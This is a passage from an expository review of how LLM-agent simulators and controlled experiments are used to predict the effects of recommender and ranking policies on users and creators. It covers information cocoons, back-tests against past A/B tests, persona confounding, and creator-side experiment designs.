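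Each video in this system consists of a category, a length, hashtags, a title and 50 numbers that describe its content, with no footage. When a user is shown a video, the simulator first checks its hook, the strength of its opening moments. If the hook is too weak, the user swipes away at once. Otherwise the simulator compares the video's 50 numbers with 50 that represent the user's interests, and uses the match to draw a watch time and then set the chances of a like, share or comment. Language models write personas and captions, plan creators' campaigns and predict trends.

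Each simulated creator belongs to an elite, active or casual tier, and the tiers are sized so that a small minority make most of the videos. A creator's characteristics affect how strong a video's hook is and how likely the video is to spread. Researchers can replace the platform's recommendation, promotion or governance rules one at a time and keep the rest of the simulated world the same, so that they can trace any difference in outcomes to that change.

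This design makes long runs practical, but it shares a weakness with rule-based simulators. If a new policy encourages an unfamiliar style of video, the simulated viewers react according to thresholds and formulas that the researchers set earlier. The language model is most useful in tests of AI tools for creators, because a simulated creator who plans a campaign with an AI assistant is doing much the same thing as a real creator who uses one.

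*CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who use a language model to revise their documents repeatedly to raise their rank. The ranker is also a language model, and it stays fixed throughout. Over the revisions, the features that the ranker rewarded matched independent judgements of quality less and less well, though the pattern varied considerably across the six subject areas. Control runs with arbitrary rewriting helped separate the effect of chasing rank from that of rewriting itself. Evaluating the ranker only on the original documents would have missed the decline. *CHASE* notes that the simulation doesn't show that existing search or recommendation systems produce these dynamics.

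### Fifteen rounds of shopping and retraining

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of recommender by following them closely as they learn from their own effects, which none of the studies above does. An information cocoon is much the same as a filter bubble.

A traditional sequential recommender gives every item its own label and scores items against the user's recent history. A generative recommender describes each item with a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and generates its next recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model generates words. Two staplers might share their first two codes and differ in the third. If the model keeps generating the same first code, it will rarely recommend items that start with other codes. But shared codes could also spread attention from a popular stapler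 to similar ones, so it wasn't clear in advance which type of recommender would narrow people's choices more.

The researchers turned 4,905 Amazon customers for office products and 19,412 for toys and games into agents. A language model wrote each agent's profile from the customer's purchase history. In each round:

1. The recommender shows every agent five items.
2. The agent picks one and gives a reason.
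3. The choice joins the agent's history and the training data.
4. The recommender retrains.

Each agent keeps a detailed memory of its last five rounds, and every five rounds the language model revises the agent's profile based on its full history. The researchers ran the 15-round simulation with two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, and two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, using the same agents and starting histories each time.

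The range of product categories on users' pages shrank in nearly every case. SASRec and Mamba4Rec had the steepest early falls. OneRec was the exception on toys, where variety at the finest category level stayed about 50% above its starting point.

To find out whether different users were also getting the same items, Yang and colleagues divided the number of items that two users' lists share by the number of different items in both lists together. Two lists of five score 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. The averages in the last round were:

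| Recommender | Family | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

The researchers conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to making users' lists alike. TIGER's results support this on both datasets, but OneRec's support it only on office products. On toys, OneRec's lists overlapped more than any other recommender's at the end, and had overlapped nearly twice as much in the fourth round.

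Two other findings concern design choices a company could vary before release. Codes built from purchase patterns led to more narrowing than codes built from the meaning of item descriptions, possibly because purchase-based codes also reflect how popular items are. Larger models kept more codes in use and were less likely to lose niche items altogether.

The amount of narrowing depends heavily on the agents' instructions. An agent must choose one of the five items in every round, even if it likes none of them, and the recommender then trains on that choice as though it showed interest. A real shopper would often buy nothing, or leave. The researchers also set the language model to always give the same answer to the same input, which removes the random variation that might lead a shopper to try something new. All four recommenders faced these conditions, so the comparison between them is probably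 more reliable than the size of the decline. The catalogue also never changed, so sellers could not respond to a neglected category by adding products.

### Whole networks of agents

On a social network, people also change whom they follow and write the posts that others read. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews simulations in which LLM agents do both. Törnberg and colleagues used one to compare recommendation algorithms, and Larooij and Törnberg used one to study platform interventions with different ways of recommending posts. In two newer simulators, Unicoon and PolicySim, a recommender delivers posts while the connections between agents change. PolicySim adds policies that control exposure.

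Changing connections matter for chronological feeds, as in Eckles's example of the relative who posts about politics. A simulated user with a fixed list of accounts could only scroll past those posts. If connections can change, the simulated user can unfollow the relative, who may then notice the smaller audience and post something else.

This freedom makes errors harder to contain. When agents read what other agents have written, one unrealistic post can set off unrealistic replies, and the recommender may then promote the whole exchange. In a simulation of individual shoppers, an error can spread from one agent to another only through the retrained model.

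### Reactions to things nobody has seen

The best argument for LLM agents is that they can react to content and designs that aren't in any log. Bougie and colleagues renamed a Neutrogena make-up remover "Neutrovia", a brand that doesn't exist, and changed nothing else. After ten rounds, the agents had given it 332 likes, compared with 468 under its real name. Reweighting logs could not have produced an estimate for Neutrovia. The direction of the difference is believable, since people prefer familiar brands.

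Agents can also react to events during a run. In RecInter, a simulator described in *Beyond Static Testbeds*, likes, reviews and purchases immediately change the item's page, so the next agent sees the updated page. Merchant agents can also reply. The simulation reproduces brand loyalty and the Matthew effect, in which early popularity leads to more popularity. These results only modestly support the simulation's accuracy, because many different rules would produce both patterns.

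The reaction to Neutrovia may come from the language model's training data, which probably mentions Neutrogena many times, and have little to do with a customer's purchase history. A new creator's name would also be unfamiliar to the model, so agents might underrate newcomers by more than real people would. ContextSim's developers acknowledge that it sometimes hallucinates when it assesses rare or recently added items. For Agent4Rec, the researchers removed any item whose genre the model could not identify from its title. This reduced invented details but also meant the agents judged only items the model seemed to know already. Evidence for these tools is therefore most limited for new content, which is the main reason to use them.

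New page designs raise a similar problem. ContextSim's agents read text, so they can't react to a thumbnail or an autoplaying video. According to the ContextSim paper, simulating continuous media feeds may also require extra components, such as preferences that keep changing over long periods.

### Agents who are too much alike

In one test, Agent4Rec's agents picked nearly as many films when two were correct as when ten were. Each agent was shown 20 films and had to pick the ones its real counterpart had watched. The published accuracy figures imply that agents picked about 11 films on average when ten were correct, and about nine when two were. With two correct, Agent4Rec was right 62% of the time and ContextSim later reached 71%, but an agent that rejected every film would have been right 90% of the time.

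Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that a working recommender mostly shows people films they like, so agents seldom face such a poor selection. That is fair if the aim is to compare good recommenders, but an auditor also needs agents that will reject a bad feed.

Simulated users don't reliably leave a bad recommender sooner than a good one. Those that got random films watched 31% of them, while those that got films from the best recommender watched 50% and were more satisfied. Yet both groups left after almost exactly three pages, out of a possible five, so a platform that judged its policies by session length would have seen no benefit from its best recommender over random recommendations.

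The agents also gave very few ratings of one or two stars. The researchers attribute this to the language model already containing information about which films are bad, which leads the agents to avoid them. Real people do watch bad films, and platforms also want to predict their complaints. ContextSim's ratings came closer to the real distribution.

Profiles don't always make agents act more like the individuals they represent. Bougie and colleagues tested several models on OPeRA, a dataset of real shopping sessions and the shoppers' survey answers about themselves. Each model had to predict a shopper's exact next action. GPT-4.1 got 21.5% right with a description of the shopper and 22.1% without one. Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 scored the same with or without the description. ContextSim, which was trained on real choices and the reasons for them, got 35%.

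This supports the criticism of "demographics in, behavior out" simulations in the position paper *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025). The paper argues that agents in these simulations may seem plausible but lack the causal reasoning needed to model how people respond to an intervention. Given the profile "retired teacher", a model may fill in whatever it associates with retired teachers. ContextSim is open to the same objection because it guesses a person's occupation from their viewing, then uses that guess to predict more viewing.

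Without a good profile, a simulated user may show very little individual taste. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social platform used only by AI agents, and compares nine ways of predicting which forum an agent will engage with next. Simple popularity rules and methods based on similarities between forums did better than methods that learn each agent's preferences. The agents' consumption patterns also differed from well-established findings about people. These agents were not built to imitate particular humans, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulators.

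How human a simulated user seems is a poor guide to how accurately it predicts real behavior. GPT-4o rated ContextSim's shopping sessions 4.2 out of 5 for seeming human, but the simulator predicted a real shopper's exact next action only about a third of the time. The developers also compared it with 55 past A/B tests, which is a much more useful check for an auditor.

Many of these agents run on small or old models, and stronger ones may remove some of the faults. But changing the model can also change the result. When LLaMA3-8B played the creators in the study of platform advice, P-MMF brought more clicks than FairRec on both datasets. With Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, FairRec brought more. Bougie and colleagues warn that the wording of prompts may matter too, especially for those that create the persona, the daily schedule and the reflections. A team choosing between two ranking policies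 would need to repeat the comparison with several models and sets of prompts, and treat the result as inconclusive if the preferred policy changes between them.

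## Checking simulators against past A/B tests

Large platforms have records of years of finished A/B tests. A back-test runs a simulator on one of these tests and compares the prediction with the recorded result. When simulations using two different language models give different answers about which policy is better, researchers need records of what real people did to decide which to believe.

### How a back-test works

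1. Pick a finished A/B test and recover both ranking policies, along with the items they could recommend at the time.
2. Freeze what was known before the test began. Each simulated user gets a real user's earlier history and nothing later.
3. Run the simulated users through both policies.
4. Compare the simulated treatment effect with the real one.

The effect ratio is the simulated effect divided by the real effect. Suppose the click rate rose from 5.0% to 5.2% in the real test and from 8.0% to 8.1% in the simulation. The ratio is 0.1 percentage points divided by 0.2, or 0.5. The simulated users click far too often, but the ratio depends only on the differences. A perfect simulator scores 1, and one that gets the direction wrong scores below 0.

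Developers hold simulators to four standards. The least demanding is that single actions are plausible, so that a simulated shopper shown a real shopper's screen does what the real shopper did next. Another is that whole sessions are realistic, with about the right length and mix of actions. An auditor cares more about the other two, which are whether the simulator ranks policies correctly and whether it gets the size of the effect right. A simulator can meet the easier standards and fail the harder ones. If real users click on 5% of items under the old policy, a simulator that clicks on a random 5% of what it sees matches their click rate, but it predicts almost no change in that rate when the ranking changes.

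### Fifty-five tests at a food platform

Bougie and colleagues back-tested ContextSim on 55 past A/B tests at a large food recommendation platform. For each test, they created one agent per user, using only information from before the test, and predicted the average number of pages visited, the platform's main measure. They compared the simulated and real outcomes using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. ContextSim's correlation was significantly higher than that of any older simulator they tried.

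A Spearman correlation ignores the size of effects, and it can be high even when a simulator picks the wrong policy every time. Suppose users in one test visited 4.0 pages under the old policy and 4.2 under the new one, and users in another test visited 6.0 and 6.3. A simulator predicts 4.2 and 4.0 for the first test, and 6.3 and 6.0 for the second. Both comparisons are backwards, but the correlation across the four outcomes is 0.6 because the simulator correctly predicts more page visits in the second test. With 55 such pairs, all at different levels, the correlation would be above 0.99. Bougie and colleagues describe correlating outcomes across the tests and don't mention adjusting for differences in level between them. Their result therefore doesn't establish how often ContextSim chose the better policy.

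They also used ContextSim to choose settings for a working recommender, deployed those settings and measured what real users did:

| How the team chose the settings | Viewing ratio | Items liked | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing settings | 0.521 | 5.44 | 3.82 |
| By nDCG, an offline accuracy score | 0.535 | 5.52 | 3.86 |
| By SimUSER | 0.561 | 5.80 | 4.09 |
| By ContextSim | 0.589 | 6.12 | 4.24 |

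The settings chosen using ContextSim raised the viewing ratio by 13%, compared with under 3% for those chosen using nDCG. This is the best evidence so far that a simulator with LLM agents can help a company choose between policies, because the settings were chosen before their effects on real users were measured.

The figures have no margins of error, and the four rows may not come from the same period. *SimUSER* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports an identical baseline row. If the team deployed the settings at different times, a change of season or menu could account for some of the gain. The table also covers only settings that some method had picked as the best. A simulator that is good at finding winners may still reject other good policies, which the company would discover only by trying them. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* partly addresses this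 by including a setting with little expected benefit in a live experiment, to test whether simulation can rule out poor policies.

### Page designs and the direction of the effect

Two other companies have back-tested simulators on visual changes and published how often the simulator correctly predicted the direction of the effect. The results are only indirectly relevant to ranking.

*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) tested its simulator on 50 past changes to the look of online shops on Shopify. Its agents browse the live shop in a web browser and see screenshots as well as text. The researchers built the agents' profiles from customer sessions that were not part of the A/B tests. With 600 agents per shop, a simulation took about five minutes. In 77% of cases (95% confidence interval: 66% to 87%), the simulations correctly predicted whether customers would add products to their carts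 more or less often. The correlation between the simulated and real changes in how often customers did this was 0.55.

Most of that accuracy came from data about each shop's customers, such as their price sensitivity and how much they browse before buying. When Li and colleagues removed this data and told agents only what to shop for and how to decide, the share of correctly predicted directions fell to 44%. It was 42% for agents without a memory of the session, many of which got stuck revisiting the same pages.

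At Amazon, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) checked simulated shoppers against 40 past A/B tests of visual designs (*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*). They gave a language model 935 shopper profiles in turn and asked it to score both designs from 1 to 10. It correctly predicted which design did better in 75% of the tests that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. However, each simulated shopper saw both designs side by side, while real shoppers in an A/B test see only one. When the simulated shoppers scored each design separately, accuracy fell to 40% and 45%, no better than chance.

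In the side-by-side method, the agent picks the design a shopper would prefer, so it acts more as a judge than as a user. A team could compare two feeds this way, but the result wouldn't show how someone behaves after a month with one of them.

The choice of tests also made the task easier. Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 and dropped those whose real result was ambiguous, which left fewer than half. They warn that the simulation is least trustworthy when the real effect is near zero, as most effects would be for a platform that tests many small adjustments to its ranking weights. The platform would also need to compare the simulator with always predicting that the new version will win. If 70% of the changes in a back-test were improvements, that rule would be right 70% of the time.

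*Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator called A/B Agent but doesn't check it against past A/B tests. Its agents simulate users who look at film posters and product images and get tired as they browse. The agents ranked five recommenders, from random selection to a neural network called DeepFM, in almost the same order as two accuracy scores on held-out data. The paper labels those scores "Real-World", but they are offline metrics calculated from old ratings and purchases, so the match doesn't show whether live users would agree with the agents.

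A/B Agent also illustrates how changing a simulator's language model can change the size of the differences between policies without changing their ranking. On Amazon fashion products, all three language models that Zhang and colleagues tried gave the same order by click rate, but DeepFM's lead over random selection was 3.8 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

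### One ranking change and eight simulators

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, measured the size of the effect directly, and did so for a change in ranking. Their benchmark, UserArena, contains 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 users of one of Asia's largest online marketplaces. It records what was on the screen before each of 13 kinds of action, from scrolling to buying. A simulator goes through checks at five levels:

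- whether its outputs are valid commands
- whether it takes the same next action as the real shopper
- whether its sessions have a realistic length and sequence
- whether different groups of shoppers behave differently in the right ways
- whether totals such as the click rate match

None of these five levels involves a change of policy. For that, Zhao and colleagues took one pair of ranking policies that the marketplace had compared in an A/B test. They assigned 5,000 simulated users to each policy and calculated the difference in clicks per item shown. They did this for eight simulators, including their own, OPTD. It learns from a teacher model that has read a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session. The table combines the effect ratios with results from the earlier checks on single sessions, which covered only five of the eight:

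| Simulator | Next-action accuracy | Error in average session length (actions) | Error in click rate | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.320 | 1.72 | 0.003 | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.290 | 1.77 | 0.108 | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.311 | 2.86 | 0.023 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.190 | 3.72 | 0.028 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.250 | 6.47 | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | – | – | – | 0.004 |
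| GPT-6-Sol | – | – | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | – | – | 2.154 |

The best simulator predicted the next action correctly only about a third of the time. This measure is strict because it counts a click as correct only if it is on the right product, and because it leaves out scrolling, which is easy to predict. Individual errors can cancel out over thousands of users, so a simulator with low accuracy may still estimate the total effect well. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. Customer-R1 was almost as accurate as OPTD, but it detected less than a fifth of the real effect.

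A good match on the overall click rate did not guarantee a good effect ratio either. STA had the largest click-rate error of the five simulators but the second-best effect ratio. Session length was a better guide, because the simulators rank in the same order on that measure as on the effect ratio. This may mean that realistic sessions matter more than realistic clicks, but five simulators and one policy change are thin evidence.

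All eight simulators predicted the right direction, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate. A simulator that guesses has an even chance of being right about one pair of policies, and the eight results are not independent, because six of the simulators run on the same small language model and all eight used the same division of users. If the 5,000 users on the new policy happened to be slightly more likely to click, every simulator's result would have shifted in the same direction. A ratio of 0.004 is also, in practice, a prediction of no effect.

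Chance could also account for some of the differences in size. Zhao and colleagues give neither the size of the real effect nor a margin of error. Suppose the real click rate rose from 5.0% to 5.2% and each simulated user saw 40 items. Even a perfect simulator would then often miss the effect by 0.07 percentage points, and its ratio could easily fall between 0.3 and 1.7. The ratios for OPTD and GPT-6-Sol would both be within that range. Simulated effects can be very uncertain in practice. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* reports a simulated gain in clicks of 1.15% for the best of three new models, with an interval from −1.71% to 4.01%.

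The two GPT-6 models overestimated the effect, and the smaller trained models underestimated it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't by itself make a model react to a ranking change as strongly as people do. If a simulator doubled every effect, an auditor could correct it by halving its predictions. That simulator would be more useful than one whose ratio of predicted to actual effect averaged 1 but swung between −1 and 3. An auditor needs back-tests on many pairs of policies to tell which kind of simulator they have.

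A simulator that does well on one set of tests may not do well on another. *AlignUSER* (2026), from the group that built ContextSim, reports a significantly higher correlation than SimUSER's on 55 tests from a food platform, but in UserArena it detected 2% of the effect. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues adapted AlignUSER to a small model and a different kind of site, but an auditor who buys a simulator will usually have to adapt it too.

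### When the treatment changes the person

An A/B test works because random assignment makes the two groups alike before they see anything. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated person may differ from one policy to the other, even though simulated experiments appear to improve on random assignment by testing both policies on the same person.

A language model fills in details missing from a profile using everything else in the prompt, including the treatment. In one example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about training, or someone less active if the coach talks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from the model having simulated two different men.

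The same thing could happen with a feed. Suppose the profile is "a 30-year-old woman", and the new policy shows more complaints about buses. After reading the new feed, the model plays a bus commuter in 70% of runs, compared with 40% under the old feed. Suppose also that commuters reply to 3% of posts and other people to 1%, whatever the policy. The simulated reply rate is 2.4% under the new policy and 1.8% under the old one. The simulation reports an increase of a third, although the policy has no effect on anyone. Statisticians call this confounding. In general,

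simulated effect = effect on a fixed group of people + difference caused by the change in who they are

The second term can be positive or negative, so it can exaggerate an effect, hide it or reverse it.

To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people about something the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. They measure the distance between the answers under the two treatments by adding up the differences in the share giving each answer and halving the total. If 70% say they are commuters under one policy and 40% under the other, the distance is 0.3. The researchers tested six language models, with profiles that gave only age and sex. In one setting, the simulated people read a leading statement about immigration and then answered a survey question. In two others, they talked with a recommender that praised or criticised a particular book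 or film. The distance was substantial across models and settings, though it was very small for two of the weaker models in the film test. Lin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model's answers may shift more because it is better at inferring background details that the profile leaves out.

Their remedy is to fill in the missing details and hold them fixed:

1. Run both treatments and ask the simulated person about a further attribute, such as income or how they choose books.
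2. Pick one of the answers at random from the two treatments together, and add it to the profile.
3. Run both treatments again with the longer profile, and repeat until the distance is small enough.

In the bus example, this would make the woman a commuter in 55% of cases under both policies. The reply rate would be 2.1% either way, so the false effect would disappear.

In the survey, the distance first rose for several models as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, but it eventually fell, and it fell further once they added questions related to the topic. In the book and film conversations, the method worked well for some models but hardly improved GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues had no human results to compare them with, so they could not tell whether the estimates were right.

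Agents built from long viewing or purchase histories may drift less than agents defined only by age and sex, because the model has less to invent. An auditor can check for drift by questioning the agents after each policy is simulated. In a long simulation, it would be safer to ask about birthplace than political views, because a feed can change political views, as the experiment on X found.

A back-test alone doesn't remove this worry. A simulator that reacts too weakly to new rankings could get the right total when drift adds to the effect, but fail on a change where drift opposes it. Drift may also be one reason the GPT-6 models overshot, though Zhao and colleagues did not test for it.

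### What past tests leave out

Even if a simulator uses only user histories from before a test, its language model may have been trained on later data. A model trained in 2025 may have learned which films and products became popular after a 2023 test, even if its training data didn't include the test's private results. The simulator could then favour the policy that promoted those items because of information no forecaster would have had at the time.

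Researchers can also unintentionally fit a simulator to known outcomes. One group built SimUSER, AlignUSER and ContextSim and evaluated all three on 55 tests, apparently the same ones, so it could have used what it learned from each simulator to design the next. Li and colleagues likewise chose the number of agents using the same 50 shops that produced their main result, though accuracy had levelled off well before 600 agents. The best way to avoid this problem is to record a prediction before a live test starts and publish it whatever the result.

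Past A/B tests are also a selective sample. Engineers test only policies they already think are promising and safe enough to show to people, so there are few past tests of radical changes to check a simulator against. Companies then choose which results to publish.

The back-tests also cover only pages visited, clicks, additions to a cart and subscriptions. These measures can be ambiguous, since someone on a food platform may visit more pages because the recommendations are appealing or because they can't find anything to eat. None of the back-tests checks whether a simulator can predict that a recommender change will narrow the range of content, shift political views or worsen service for a minority.

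Nobody seems to have run a comparable back-test of simulated creators, and suitable records are scarce. *Creator-Side Recommender System* reports that the number of active creators rises too slowly to measure in a single experiment. It therefore tracks creators' exposure in each experiment and measures activity in a longer one that combined several versions of the system. A record like that can test a prediction about the whole series of changes but not about any one of them.

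Matching past A/B tests may be the wrong goal for a simulator when creators respond to the change. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that a platform launched in two phases. The A/B tests before each launch found no significant effect, so a simulator that reproduced them perfectly would have predicted no gain. But engagement rose after launch, plausibly because creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format.

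## Controlled experiments on creators and users

Researchers can measure creators' responses directly by changing what a ranking rewards and recording what people make next. In a laboratory, they control the ranking completely and can read every draft, but the participants are often students competing for small prizes. On a live platform, the creators and audiences are real, but creators in different experimental groups compete for the same viewers, which makes the results harder to interpret.

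### Contests to rank first

Nimrod Raifer and colleagues ran ranking competitions among students, reported in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). Each student wrote a document for a search query and tried to get it to the top of the results. After each round, the students saw the new ranking and could edit their documents before the next round.

The students' main strategy was to imitate past winners, and over successive rounds their documents became more like the ones that had ranked highest. Raifer and colleagues also analysed the contest as a repeated game in which each author tries to limit how much they could regret a choice. Imitation is a good strategy at the equilibrium of that game, which matches what the students did.

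The contests support the exposure game's prediction that creators who compete for one audience will make similar things. They are weaker evidence that authors reach an equilibrium by reasoning, because a student who copied the last winner without thinking would have behaved in much the same way. Everyone in a contest competed for the same query, so the contests could not show whether authors would spread into niches, as the exposure game predicts at low temperatures.

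In *Driving the Herd* (2021), Gregory Goren and colleagues used similar contests to test whether a search engine could deliberately change what authors write. One technique relied on herding, in which people copy what seems to have worked for others. Another biased the ranking function towards a chosen property. The researchers targeted the documents' topic, length and use of the query's words, and obtained the kinds of change they wanted.

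This is direct evidence that authors supply more of whatever a ranking rewards. But the authors were editing short texts, which takes little time. A video-maker who wants to imitate last month's top-ranked video may need new equipment, skills or collaborators, so the response on a video platform could be slower and weaker.

### Users who act with the algorithm in mind

Users can be strategic too. Someone may skip a song they like because they don't want a week of similar songs. Sarah Cen and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour in their 2024 paper *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and gave participants different descriptions of how its recommendation algorithm worked. People who believed the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who believed it learned mainly from listening time.

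Some participants may have pressed the buttons more because the researchers had drawn attention to them. Cen and colleagues also varied the incentives, and concluded from the responses that a wish to please the experimenters was not the main cause. In a later survey, nearly half of the participants reported trying to steer the algorithms they use in everyday life. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

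Any forecast that treats clicks as a fixed reaction to content can be wrong when users act strategically. The earlier calculation for X's heavier reply weight, for example, assumed that people would reply to each post as often as before. But some users may stop arguing with posts that annoy them if they learn that replying brings more posts of the same kind. X published its weights, which may have changed users' behaviour in addition to any effect of the weights themselves.

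### Why a test can show an effect that a launch won't

Suppose ten creators on a platform each get 100 views a day, and viewers won't watch more than 1,000 videos a day in total. The platform tests a boost on half the creators. Their views rise to 110 a day each, and the other creators' views fall to 90. The test shows a gap of 20 percentage points, made up of a 10% gain and a 10% loss. But if the platform then boosts everyone, all ten creators compete on equal terms again and get 100 views each.

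The same error affects the measured change in creators' uploads. If each 10% change in views changes a creator's uploads by 1%, the boosted creators upload 1% more and the others 1% less. The test shows a two-point gain in uploads, which disappears at launch.

Boosting fewer creators solves only part of the problem. If the platform boosts one creator in a thousand, that creator's views rise to 110 and each of the others loses about 0.01 views. The control group now accurately shows outcomes under the old policy, but the 10% gain is correct only for a creator boosted alone, not for a launch that boosts everyone.

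Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, warn that the results of their Twitter experiment don't predict the effect of boosting everyone, because multiplying every post's score by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged. The experiment boosted only about 0.8% of active users, so the boost hardly affected anyone else.

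Most recommender changes favour some creators over others, so part of a measured gap may be real. It is hard to separate the redistribution that will remain after launch from the part that exists only because the experiment treats some creators differently.

### Separate worlds and clusters of friends

One solution is the complete separation that Snap tried, which splits viewers and creators into groups and shows viewers only videos by creators in their own group. Kuaishou used it for the test described in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, on Kwai, its short-video app with over 10 million creators. The company was testing a system that looks for suitable viewers for each new video, as well as suitable videos for each viewer. All the creators competing for a viewer were under the same policy, so a boost to every creator in the treated group would have cancelled out, as it would at launch.

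This design assumes that a small world works like the whole platform, although its viewers have less to choose from.

By the end of 21 days, 2.9% more creators were uploading each day. In its usual seven-day experiments, the company relied on creators' exposure instead. Each 1% increase in the number of new videos reaching a set number of views was associated with a 0.13% increase in daily active creators. That ratio may not hold for a different policy. Kwai creators can see likes and comments but not watch time, so a policy that brought them longer views and fewer likes might encourage them less.

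*Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) describes a less drastic separation that LinkedIn has used, called ego clusters. The experimenters choose a sample of members, the egos, whose posting they want to measure. They leave an ego's own feed alone and change the feeds of the ego's connections. In those feeds, the ego's posts compete with everyone else's under the new policy, much as they would after a full launch. They then compare egos whose connections had the new policy with egos whose connections had the old one.

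Ego-cluster experiments rely on the assumption that a creator's audience is mostly direct connections. This is reasonable on LinkedIn but much less so on an app where most viewers are strangers. Each cluster also yields only one measurement, so experimenters can detect only fairly large effects. If somebody is connected to egos in both groups, the clusters overlap and the measured effect is too small.

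LinkedIn used the method to test two ways of directing likes and comments to creators who would value them. The older one was a simple rule that valued extra feedback at exp(−expected feedback), which is 1 for a member who expects none, 0.37 for one who expects a single response and 0.05 for one who expects three. Compared with a feed that ignored creators' interests, the rule raised the number of creators who kept posting from one week to the next by 5.26%.

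Tu and colleagues then replaced the rule with a model that predicts how likely a member is to post in the coming week from their other activity and the feedback they received in the past month. They calculated how much one more piece of feedback would raise that probability, and the feed favoured posts by members for whom the increase was largest. The number of retained creators rose by a further 3.5%, but the p-value was 0.19, so the extra gain could easily be due to chance. The model did increase the number of people who got a response to a public contribution, by 4.9%.

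The model learned from ordinary records, in which members who get more feedback also tend to post more. Some of them may post more because they are well connected or looking for a job. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may not be the cause. The ego-cluster test is better evidence than the model's accuracy on old data because it measures what happened when LinkedIn redistributed feedback among members.

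### Merging two rankings

A platform can also keep everyone in one world and give creators in each group the positions they would have had if their policy applied to everybody. This is counterfactual interleaving, which works as follows:

1. Rank all the posts by the old policy, and then rank them all again by the new policy.
2. Give each treated creator's post its place in the new ranking, and each control creator's post its place in the old one.
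3. Fill the remaining places with posts by creators outside the experiment.
4. If two posts need the same place, decide their order at random.

Suppose the old ranking is A, B, C, D, E and the new one is A, E, D, C, B. The author of B is in the control group, the author of D is in the treatment group, and the others are outside the experiment. B goes in second place, as in the old ranking, and D goes in third place, as in the new one, so the viewer might see A, B, D, C, E. If the new policy only multiplied every score by 16, the two rankings would be identical, and the test would correctly show no effect.

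A simpler method randomly labels each place in the feed "old" or "new" and fills it with the best remaining post from that group. But this changes the feed even if the two policies are the same. If both policies rank two treated posts above two control posts, the labels "new, old, new, old" would force a control post into second place.

Facebook Marketplace ran counterfactual interleaving on only a small share of sellers, such as 1%, so that two items rarely needed the same place. Most platforms have too little traffic to learn much from so few creators. Larger groups lead to more conflicts over places, and *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* shows that settling these by a coin toss can bias the result. If 5% of creators are in the treatment group and 95% in the control group, treated posts will often lose the places they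 should have near the top of the feed, where viewers look most. The LinkedIn paper proposes giving posts from the smaller group a better chance of keeping their places.

Interleaving shows today's posts in the positions they would have after a launch, but it does not reproduce the posts that rival creators would then make. If only 1% of creators learn that football videos now do well, they can switch to football and face little competition. After a full launch, many other creators would switch too, and each would gain less. A separate world comes closer to a full launch because everyone in it is adapting to the same policy, though the experiment has to run long enough for them to adapt.

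### The response to one more like

Another approach is to run an experiment that doesn't resemble a launch and use a model to correct for the difference. In September 2021, Twitter randomly assigned about 4.9 million users who had tweeted to a boosted group or a control group. For two weeks, the ranking system multiplied the scores of boosted users' tweets by 16. Mummalaneni and colleagues compared what the two groups did over the following two weeks.

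During the boost, boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so a minority of accounts received most of the extra engagement. Afterwards, boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter. They also wrote an average of 0.66 more tweets, a 1.7% increase over the control group's average of 38.26.

The researchers used the random boost to estimate how much each user would do in response to one additional like, retweet or reply. Ordinary records can't show this, because active users both post more and receive more engagement. To forecast the effect of a launch, an auditor could multiply each creator's estimated response by the change in engagement that the new policy would bring them, which another model would have to predict. For a general boost that changes nobody's engagement, the forecast would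 correctly be zero.

The method assumes that the boost affected later behaviour only through engagement, but the boost may also have affected behaviour by bringing people new followers. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no systematic evidence that this biased their estimates, but they could not rule it out.

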